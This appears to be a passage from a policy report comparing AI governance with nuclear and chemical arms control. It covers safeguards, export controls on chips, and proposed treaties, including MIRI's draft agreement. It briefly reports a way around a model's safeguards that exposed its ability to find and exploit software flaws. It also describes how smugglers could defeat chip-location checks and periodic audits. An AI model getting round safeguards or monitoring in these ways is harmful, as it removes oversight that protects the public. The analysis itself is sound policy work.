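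Supporters, including then-IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei, preferred partial inspections to none. India was very unlikely to disarm, and 34 years of restrictions had not persuaded it to. The exemption did bring more reactors under inspection, but India decides whether each new reactor is civilian or military. India's additional protocol has been in force since July 2014. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* confirms in a footnote that it is attached to an item-specific agreement. The protocol deals mainly with reporting exports and gives inspectors no general right to look for undeclared activities.

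No member has left the NPT to seek a deal like the exemption India received in 2008. This counts against the more alarming predictions, though few members could expect the same treatment. Pakistan asked for an exemption and did not get one. India had a large market and American support, so other outsiders can learn little from its case about what they could obtain.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and allowed full inspections from 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites that might hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

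North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT again on 10 January 2003. Article X of the treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served almost all of that notice in 1993. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the IAEA's board declared the country in further non-compliance a month later and reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Eight years after the withdrawal announcement, the treaty's members had still issued no statement on it.

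The brief period of inspections was useful because, without samples from inside North Korea, the IAEA would have had much less reason to doubt the country's declaration. North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was also more informative than a refusal to join would have been, since states stay out of treaties for many reasons. North Korea is the only member that has ever announced it was leaving the NPT, and it tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later.

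### The Additional Protocol

The safeguards of the 1980s accounted well for the material states declared but were poor at finding anything else. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA then drew up the *Additional Protocol*, approved in 1997. States that accept it must also declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit many more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and take samples to check for traces of undeclared work.

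The Additional Protocol is voluntary, even for NPT members. By 30 June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 47 states had full safeguards without the protocol at the end of 2024. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were among the states not on the IAEA's list at that date. The lack of a protocol is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Brazil, for example, wants to protect its centrifuge designs and objects to new duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons.

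The extra access lets the IAEA draw broader conclusions about a country. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both full safeguards and the protocol. It had not finished checking for undeclared activities in the other 62. For another 31 states, which had full safeguards but no protocol, it could conclude only that *declared* material had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Similarly, an AI verifier that examined only the models developers declared could draw conclusions only about those models.

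### Iran after February 2021

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from January 2016, without ever bringing it into force. It stopped on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors could still visit declared facilities, but they no longer received updated declarations under the protocol or had the wider access to other sites that it provides. They also lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) therefore gives no figure for Iran's current stock of centrifuges. The agency says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material until Iran applies the protocol again.

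In the same month, Iran stopped following a rule that requires states to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. Under the older version of the rule, a state could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

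Inspectors also lost most of their access to declared sites because of the attacks, which the United States joined. The agency withdrew its staff for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such a stock every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025. Commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but could not show whether the uranium was still there.

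On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act this time because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, voted against the resolution. The board had found Iran in non-compliance more than a year earlier. The UK government (2026) complained that the board's patience since then had not improved Iran's cooperation.

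Iran replied in November that it could not discuss inspections while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA's information had to stay confidential. A state that expects another attack might hesitate to tell inspectors where its surviving equipment is, even if it has nothing to hide. Iran's refusal since June 2025 is therefore weaker evidence than a refusal in peacetime would be. Its earlier failure to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites is stronger evidence, because the board dates it from 2019, six years before the attacks.

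Iran might still leave the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) covered the debate on 13 November. Ten days later, the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Because Iran is a member, the IAEA can find it in breach of its obligations. Israel, which never joined, has no comparable duty to open all its nuclear sites, so the agency cannot report it for keeping them closed.

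### Chemical weapons and trade with non-members

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans all chemical weapons for its members. They must declare and destroy any stocks and let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit military sites and commercial chemical plants. Nearly every state has joined. Israel signed but has not ratified the convention, and Egypt and North Korea never signed.

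Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different limits on trade.

| Schedule | Typical contents | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons such as sarin, with few peaceful uses | Forbidden |
| 2 | Ingredients with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, used in inks | Allowed with a certificate until 29 April 2000, then forbidden |
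| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, used in plastics | Allowed with a certificate |

The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* contains the rule for Schedule 1, and *Export administration regulations* contains the American rules that implement all three limits. Even a member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes such as medical research, according to the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000* (2000).

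A government outside the treaty that imports Schedule 3 chemicals must certify that buyers will use them only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on to another country. It must also list the quantities, the intended uses and each user's name and address, according to treaty text published by Acts Online. It therefore has to disclose some of what members disclose.

Some evidence suggests that the trade limits encouraged states to join. American chemical companies, which lobbied for the treaty, estimated in 1997 that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it came into force, though the companies' lobbying was only one influence on the vote.

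Other evidence suggests the limits had little effect. Many countries that joined later had hardly any chemical industry to protect. The three-year delay before the Schedule 2 ban gave outsiders time to join, but Israel, Egypt and North Korea stayed out for security reasons. Egypt, for example, has long linked its decision to Israel's nuclear weapons, and cheaper chemicals would not settle that dispute.

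Members have also been slow to put the limits into their own laws. An OPCW count for its 2012 conference found that 108 members (57%) had fully adopted the Schedule 2 ban and 62% required certificates for Schedule 3. The ban still had gaps twelve years after it was due to take effect, although a non-member could have trouble buying from the large exporters.

### Syria's accession

The threat of force brought Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syrian government forces. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined in September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried the last of these out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war.

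Inspectors soon detected traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared, and the government's explanations kept changing. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, a new government let inspectors visit undeclared sites. The OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the weapons programme, far more than Assad's government had declared.

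Syria's membership still helped, because the declared chemicals could have killed a great many people and inspectors could not have removed them without the government's consent. But a state that joins to avoid an attack has good reason to declare only as much as it must to prevent the attack.

### How sensors detect a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force. Of the 44 named states that must ratify it, eight have never done so and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The organisation preparing for the treaty, the CTBTO, has nevertheless built a worldwide network of sensors. North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts none of the sensors, but the network detected all six of its nuclear tests.

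An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, mainly producing P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock in the direction they travel. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce more S-waves, which shake the ground from side to side. At Japanese stations that recorded North Korea's 2009 test, the S-waves were only a fifth as strong as the P-waves, according to Discover's *How Seismic and Radiation Monitoring Reveal North Korea's Nuclear Secrets*. A Japanese meteorologist said that natural earthquakes produce this pattern only very rarely.

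More than 100 stations contributed to the analysis of North Korea's nuclear test on 3 September 2017, according to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*. Analysts compared the arrival times of the seismic waves to place the explosion in the area of the country's test site. They first estimated its magnitude at 5.8 and later revised this to 6.1. Each whole step in magnitude means ground movement ten times as large, so the revision roughly doubled the estimated ground movement (10^0.3 ≈ 2).

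Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place, but not that it was nuclear. Splitting atoms produces radioactive xenon, a gas that can escape through cracks in the rock and drift across borders. After North Korea's test of 12 February 2013, 94 seismic stations and two stations that detect very low sounds recorded the explosion. On 23 April, the CTBTO announced that stations in Japan and Russia had also detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test. Half of the xenon-133 decays about every five days, so only about a thousandth is left after fifty days. If the rock seals well, none may escape.

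Analysts can disagree at first about whether a tremor is natural. On 23 September 2017, Chinese officials called a magnitude 3.4 tremor near North Korea's test site a "suspected explosion", while the CTBTO and a South Korean official thought it was natural (Fortune, 2017). The South Korean official said a man-made event also produces detectable sound waves. If the test-ban treaty enters into force, members would be able to request on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but only on the territory of members.

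The sensors detect nuclear tests, so they can miss a country that builds weapons without testing them. South Africa built six nuclear bombs without a full test and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Detection also does not stop a determined government from testing. North Korea carried out five more tests after the Security Council imposed sanctions over its first in 2006.

### Signals from AI development

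AI development produces no signal as distinctive as the shock wave or radioactive xenon from a nuclear test. Satellites can sometimes detect the heat from a large data centre, but the heat from training a dangerous model looks much like the heat from answering customers' questions.

Training a model in secret resembles enriching uranium in secret, because both can be done in an ordinary-looking building. Inspectors usually need access, an informant or good intelligence to find out what happens inside an enrichment plant. At Isfahan, the IAEA can watch vehicles arriving at a tunnel without knowing what they carry. A verifier with satellite images of a suspected data centre would often know about as little.

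Publishing an open-weight model may be the closest thing to a test explosion, since testers in any country can then examine it without the developer's help. But a developer can avoid this by keeping its model private. States also sometimes want others to know about their weapons, to deter an attack, whereas a company can profit from a model that outsiders know nothing about.

### Scarce materials and copied models

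Nuclear safeguards rely on bombs needing highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and have few civilian uses. Advanced AI chips are also difficult to make, and only a handful of companies can produce them, so controlling their sale might require the cooperation of fewer parties than the 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But businesses already use millions of these chips for ordinary work, so a verifier cannot treat each one as suspicious.

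The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model here. Its inspectors deal with private companies and with materials that have both peaceful and military uses, and its schedules put the strictest limits on chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses. A similar scheme for AI could set strict rules for the largest clusters and leave small ones alone. But governments would have to revise their limits much more often, because the compute needed for a given AI ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year, while the quantity at which a scheduled chemical is dangerous stays roughly the same.

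A larger difference is that models can be copied. A country that gives away 25 kg of enriched uranium has 25 kg less, and the recipient cannot turn it into 50. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Whoever has the file can make another copy in hours. Controls on materials can therefore slow the training of a new model, but they do little about one that has already leaked.

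### Whether a company resembles a state

The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention bind states, which then make laws for the companies on their territory. No higher authority can easily force a state to join. But if an American AI company declines a voluntary test, Congress could make the test compulsory and a court could order the company to hand over documents. The company resembles a state outside a treaty only while its government chooses not to act.

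A foreign developer can be more like India or North Korea. The United States cannot send inspectors to a laboratory in Hangzhou without China's agreement, even if the laboratory would accept them. A treaty between the two governments would settle the terms of inspection for both countries' companies at once, while under a voluntary scheme each company decides separately whether to join.

Companies are also harder to keep track of than states. Fewer than 200 states were eligible to join the NPT, and the IAEA knows exactly which ones have not joined, but nobody has a complete list of AI developers. Unlike states, companies can move abroad, merge with a competitor or reopen under a new name a month later.

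### Writers who reject the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine, not a weapon. A treaty can ban nuclear tests without affecting most of the economy, but limits on AI would also affect hospitals, banks and schools. His argument is stronger against rules for AI in general than against rules for a few very large training runs, which most users of AI never carry out.

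Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, argue against copying nuclear governance in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject non-proliferation as a goal in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think too many people already know how to build capable models, and that the falling cost of training would make any limit increasingly hard to enforce. A policy that depends on keeping AI in a few hands could also fail completely after a single leak. They would rather prepare society for widespread AI, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks.

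Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He thinks that, with enough preparation, governments could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level already managed in nuclear arms control. They would have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and start with an incomplete system that they could expand quickly if political will grew. Nuclear safeguards also started out incomplete, and the Additional Protocol strengthened them almost three decades after the NPT opened for signature.

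The disagreement depends partly on what a treaty is for. If one leaked copy of a model could cause a catastrophe, a treaty that missed a single developer could fail, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would be very hard to answer. If the aim is to warn governments early about what the largest developers can do, the treaty could still be useful with several small developers outside it. The NPT has lasted more than half a century even though three nuclear-armed states never joined, but nuclear weapons, unlike AI models, can't be copied and posted online.

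## Export controls on chips and models

A developer that joins no verification scheme still has to buy or rent chips, and export controls put the legal duty on the supplier. An American company needs a licence to sell a powerful AI chip to a Chinese customer, whether or not the customer has joined a scheme. The controls can therefore affect developers who stay out, provided they have no other source of chips. But refusing a sale gives a verifier no information about the customer's models, and controls work much less well on software because anyone can copy it.

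### Few suppliers at each step

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. Manufacturing them depends on TSMC in Taiwan for processors, ASML for lithography machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for most high-bandwidth memory. Probably only two or three plants run the process that most AI chips need, according to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI chip trade with nuclear trade. Each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are carried out by only one to three companies. The most advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 chips, so controls on them hardly affect buyers of ordinary electronics.

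The US government can restrict chips made in Taiwan because American export law also covers foreign products that depend on certain American technology. TSMC can't make advanced chips without American equipment and software, so it has to follow American rules on who may receive those chips.

### American rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls. It introduced the first ones on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023) and has revised them many times since.

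| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | More chips and more destinations need a licence |
| October 2024 | Approved foreign data centres can import chips without a licence for each order |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory comes under control |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule adds worldwide limits on chips and the first controls on model weights |
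| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to judge sales of some powerful chips to China case by case |
| June 2026 | Anthropic needs a licence to give foreigners access to two models |
| November 2026 | New limits on renting chips to Chinese companies; the Diffusion Rule formally ends |

The newest rule is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Chinese company already needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even for an office outside China, but it could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia without one. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The recommendation systems of online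 retailers and social media companies are exempt.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. For each chip, this is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes 16,000 units:

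12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 750-chip limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. A company could rent 700 chips at each of ten separate sites, but connecting them to train one model might make the sites count as linked.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes an older way of favouring trusted buyers, in which a data centre proves in advance that it meets strict standards for physical security and cybersecurity. American exporters can then ship to it under a general authorisation.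 This is a form of opt-in verification that rewards data centres with access to chips.

### Sales that both governments restrict

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips going to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Exporters had to check their customers and have the chips independently tested, and could sell China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers.

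Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then limited imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

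### Checking where a chip is

An export licence covers a chip's stated destination, but a buyer can move the chip afterwards. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported chips to have some protection against this. The options include audits of the buyer's site, statements from companies and a signal from the chip itself.

Location checks would measure how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly twice that far from Singapore. A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't make it arrive sooner, unless he extracts the chip's secret key and has another machine answer from Singapore. A slow answer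 is weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a bad connection can cause the same delay.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him, though never in writing, that they could track chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

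In mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, with the final text due in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits alone. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can bring missing chips back for the day. Random visits, which nuclear inspectors already use, would prevent this.

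### Smuggled and rented chips

American prosecutors have broken up at least one large smuggling network. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026), it used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, too few to train a model at California's threshold in 90 days.

The total is probably much larger. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At roughly 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents, this would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly 300 times as many as the smuggling network moved. This is one company's estimate, and nobody outside China has counted the chips, but other evidence suggests large gaps. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions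 on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that an associate of Nvidia's former chief executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

Chinese companies have also relied heavily on foreign data centres. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that suppliers delayed or cancelled after the November rule. It expects Chinese developers to do more of their training in China and run the finished models abroad. That could make training harder to monitor, because Washington is much less likely to obtain customer records from a data centre in Inner Mongolia than from one in Malaysia.

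### Chinese chips and the gap between models

China produced few AI chips when the controls began to have an effect. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is a third of the number of H200s later waiting in Hong Kong. Production has probably grown since, and James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market, but market share doesn't show how many chips China can make or how good they are.

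Gomes cites figures from 2025 that give the United States about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China about 15%. American companies have also invested far more, so the controls explain only part of this difference.

The gap between the two countries' best public models is narrower. In September 2026, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The most serious outcome in the browser test was running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best American models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks.

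The controls have not kept Chinese developers from releasing dangerous models. The controls may have delayed those models, but nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. DeepSeek's R1 is ambiguous evidence, although many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

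### Whether controls speed up substitution

Controls give customers a reason to find other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though European governments were American allies. On this view, every year of chip controls brings Chinese manufacturers more customers and money, until American controls no longer matter.

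Belfield replied in 2024 that the incentive to build a domestic industry already existed and that catching up would take years, if not decades. He also thought smuggling was fairly small, which is hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis estimate. Events in 2026 support his claim about the incentive. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held back imports to protect its own industry, so relaxing the controls did not end the push for substitutes. But by then Beijing had spent three years learning that Washington could cut off its supply, and it might have welcomed the chips if the controls had never existed.

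Gomes adds that restriction can make activity harder to see, because a customer who can't use a large cloud company may turn to a smuggler or a less careful provider. He expects that subsidised access to monitored computers would keep more of this activity visible, but he favours leaving model weights open and building safeguards into the chips that run the models.

### How PGP left the United States

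In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Companies could generally sell abroad only programs with short, 40-bit keys. There are 2^40 such keys, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer testing a million a second would try them all in 13 days. PGP used 128-bit keys, which would take the same computer 2^88 times as long.

Soon after Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, copies reached other countries over the internet. The US government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. US export rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's developers also published its source code on paper. In 1997, more than 70 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program. By 2000, the US government had largely abandoned the restrictions.

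The export rules on encryption did affect companies that had to obey them. Netscape, which made the best-known browser, gave foreign customers a weaker version, and in 1995 a French researcher broke its 40-bit encryption in eight days. Foreigners could still get strong encryption from a free program.

Open-weight models spread in much the same way as PGP, and American rules have mostly left them alone. The Diffusion Rule's controls on weights covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the November 2026 rule removed even those. Running a large model, however, takes far more than the home computer that PGP needed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

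1,400 / 80 = 17.5, so 18 chips

A developer that stays out of verification and is short of chips could run only a few copies of a large model, which limits how many attacks it could attempt at once. Chip controls don't stop it from running smaller models that fit on a laptop.

### The models that Anthropic switched off

Governments can control a closed model more directly, because users have to go through its developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including those living in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that officials acted after learning of a way around the safeguards that exposed the models' ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

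Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses in allied countries lost access without warning, some in the middle of a task. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with stricter safeguards.

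This was the first time Washington had enforced export controls on access to a running model, and it worked within days. But Anthropic took part in most voluntary schemes and obeyed the order. The same letter would have had little effect on Moonshot AI. The French president also warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Customers who want to avoid that risk may move to Chinese open-weight models, which no government can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

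China may also restrict exports of its own models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers installing restricted models on computers overseas but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The exemption is consistent with the lesson of PGP that export controls can't contain software once it is published, but the draft would give Beijing a say over which future models its companies can publish.

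### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

American export controls punish a country for being a rival, and a rival can do little to get off the list. Belfield proposes making access to chips depend on a country's conduct instead. An international agency would set safety and security standards for training the most capable models. Countries in his *Secure Chips Agreement* would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. The nuclear suppliers' 1992 condition works on the same principle.

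The agreement would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique number in a shared registry. Participating governments would then track chips from owner to owner and audit a random sample. Chips made later could include features that confirm their location or limit how many can work together. Only a few countries would need to join at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain.

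Chips become outdated within a few years, so an excluded country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield thinks the producing countries would also want to avoid "compute havens", places whose loose rules would attract developers as tax havens attract companies.

He accepts that the agreement could look unfair, like the NPT, and that Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates might resent losing access to chips until they had adequate rules. The agreement might also increase tension with China. He replies that China already faced export controls, and the agreement would at least give it a way to have them lifted. But a country that limits H200 imports to protect its own manufacturers may not change its safety rules to get more of them. The offer would probably be more persuasive to countries with no chip industry of their own.

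### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants a much stricter agreement. MIRI aims to prevent *superintelligence*, AI substantially better than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit training, monitor chips and ban research that would lead towards superintelligence.

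No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. The last column shows how long a hidden group of 16 chips would take at the speed assumed earlier.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |

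MIRI's proposed agreement would have banned the training of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The agreement's limit on training is one-tenth of the threshold at which the European Union imposes extra obligations.

Members of the coalition could buy chips under a presumption of approval and use its computers for permitted purposes. Wealthier members would help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders could not buy chips or chipmaking machines, and they would face trade restrictions, including import bans on their AI services.

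The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists increasingly severe steps the coalition could take if a member or outsider seemed to be working towards superintelligence: sanctions, then cyber operations to disrupt the project, then seizing or disabling its hardware. In extreme cases, the coalition could destroy models and equipment. A member could leave, but would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and would remain subject to the same measures.

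### Is partial membership enough?

The MIRI team argues that the agreement can work without every country if its members control chips, chip factories and cloud access. The argument is convincing for a country that has few chips and can't make more. Such a country could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, and its existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete.

A country that already has many chips is a harder case, because refusing to sell it new ones would take years to have much effect. With 100,000 H100s, it could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, about thirteen times California's threshold. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so 100,000 chips might be far too few, but Scher and colleagues chose low limits because of that uncertainty.

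If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country with its own chip industry and perhaps 15% of the world's AI computing power. The MIRI team therefore treats China and the United States as necessary members. In effect, it claims that a few particular countries are enough, including two rivals that currently restrict each other's AI industries.

The team cites two precedents: North Korea, which faced severe sanctions, and Iran, whose nuclear programme foreign governments repeatedly sabotaged. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and inspectors lost sight of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 attacks. Those results might be tolerable for nuclear weapons, but by the team's own account, a single project that reached superintelligence could undo the benefit of every member's caution. The team concedes that a pause without global coverage can't eliminate the risk, so partial membership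 could at best gain time and lower the odds of disaster.

### Legality and the risk of war

The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Refusing to sell chips is usually lawful, but bombing a data centre in a country that has attacked nobody would be very hard to justify. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues point out that countries have intervened before to stop violations of arms control agreements, but a state that never joined an agreement isn't bound by it and so can't violate it.

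Sabotage could also start a war, especially if the target has nuclear weapons. The MIRI team replies that the measures would escalate gradually and limit harm to others, and that the prospect of them would make a secret project not worth attempting. Whether sabotage is worth the risk of war depends on how dangerous the AI project is. As an invented example, suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, an expected loss of 5 million lives. If the project has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, stopping it saves 800 million lives on average. If the chance is 0.01%, stopping it saves 800,000, and the strike does more harm than good. People who disagree about the danger from AI will therefore disagree about the strike, even if they agree about everything else.

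This calculation holds only if the coalition attacks the right building, which is hard to identify from outside, and the attack works. A country that expects to be bombed will also hide its computers and turn inspectors away, as Iran did.

### Smaller countries and falling compute needs

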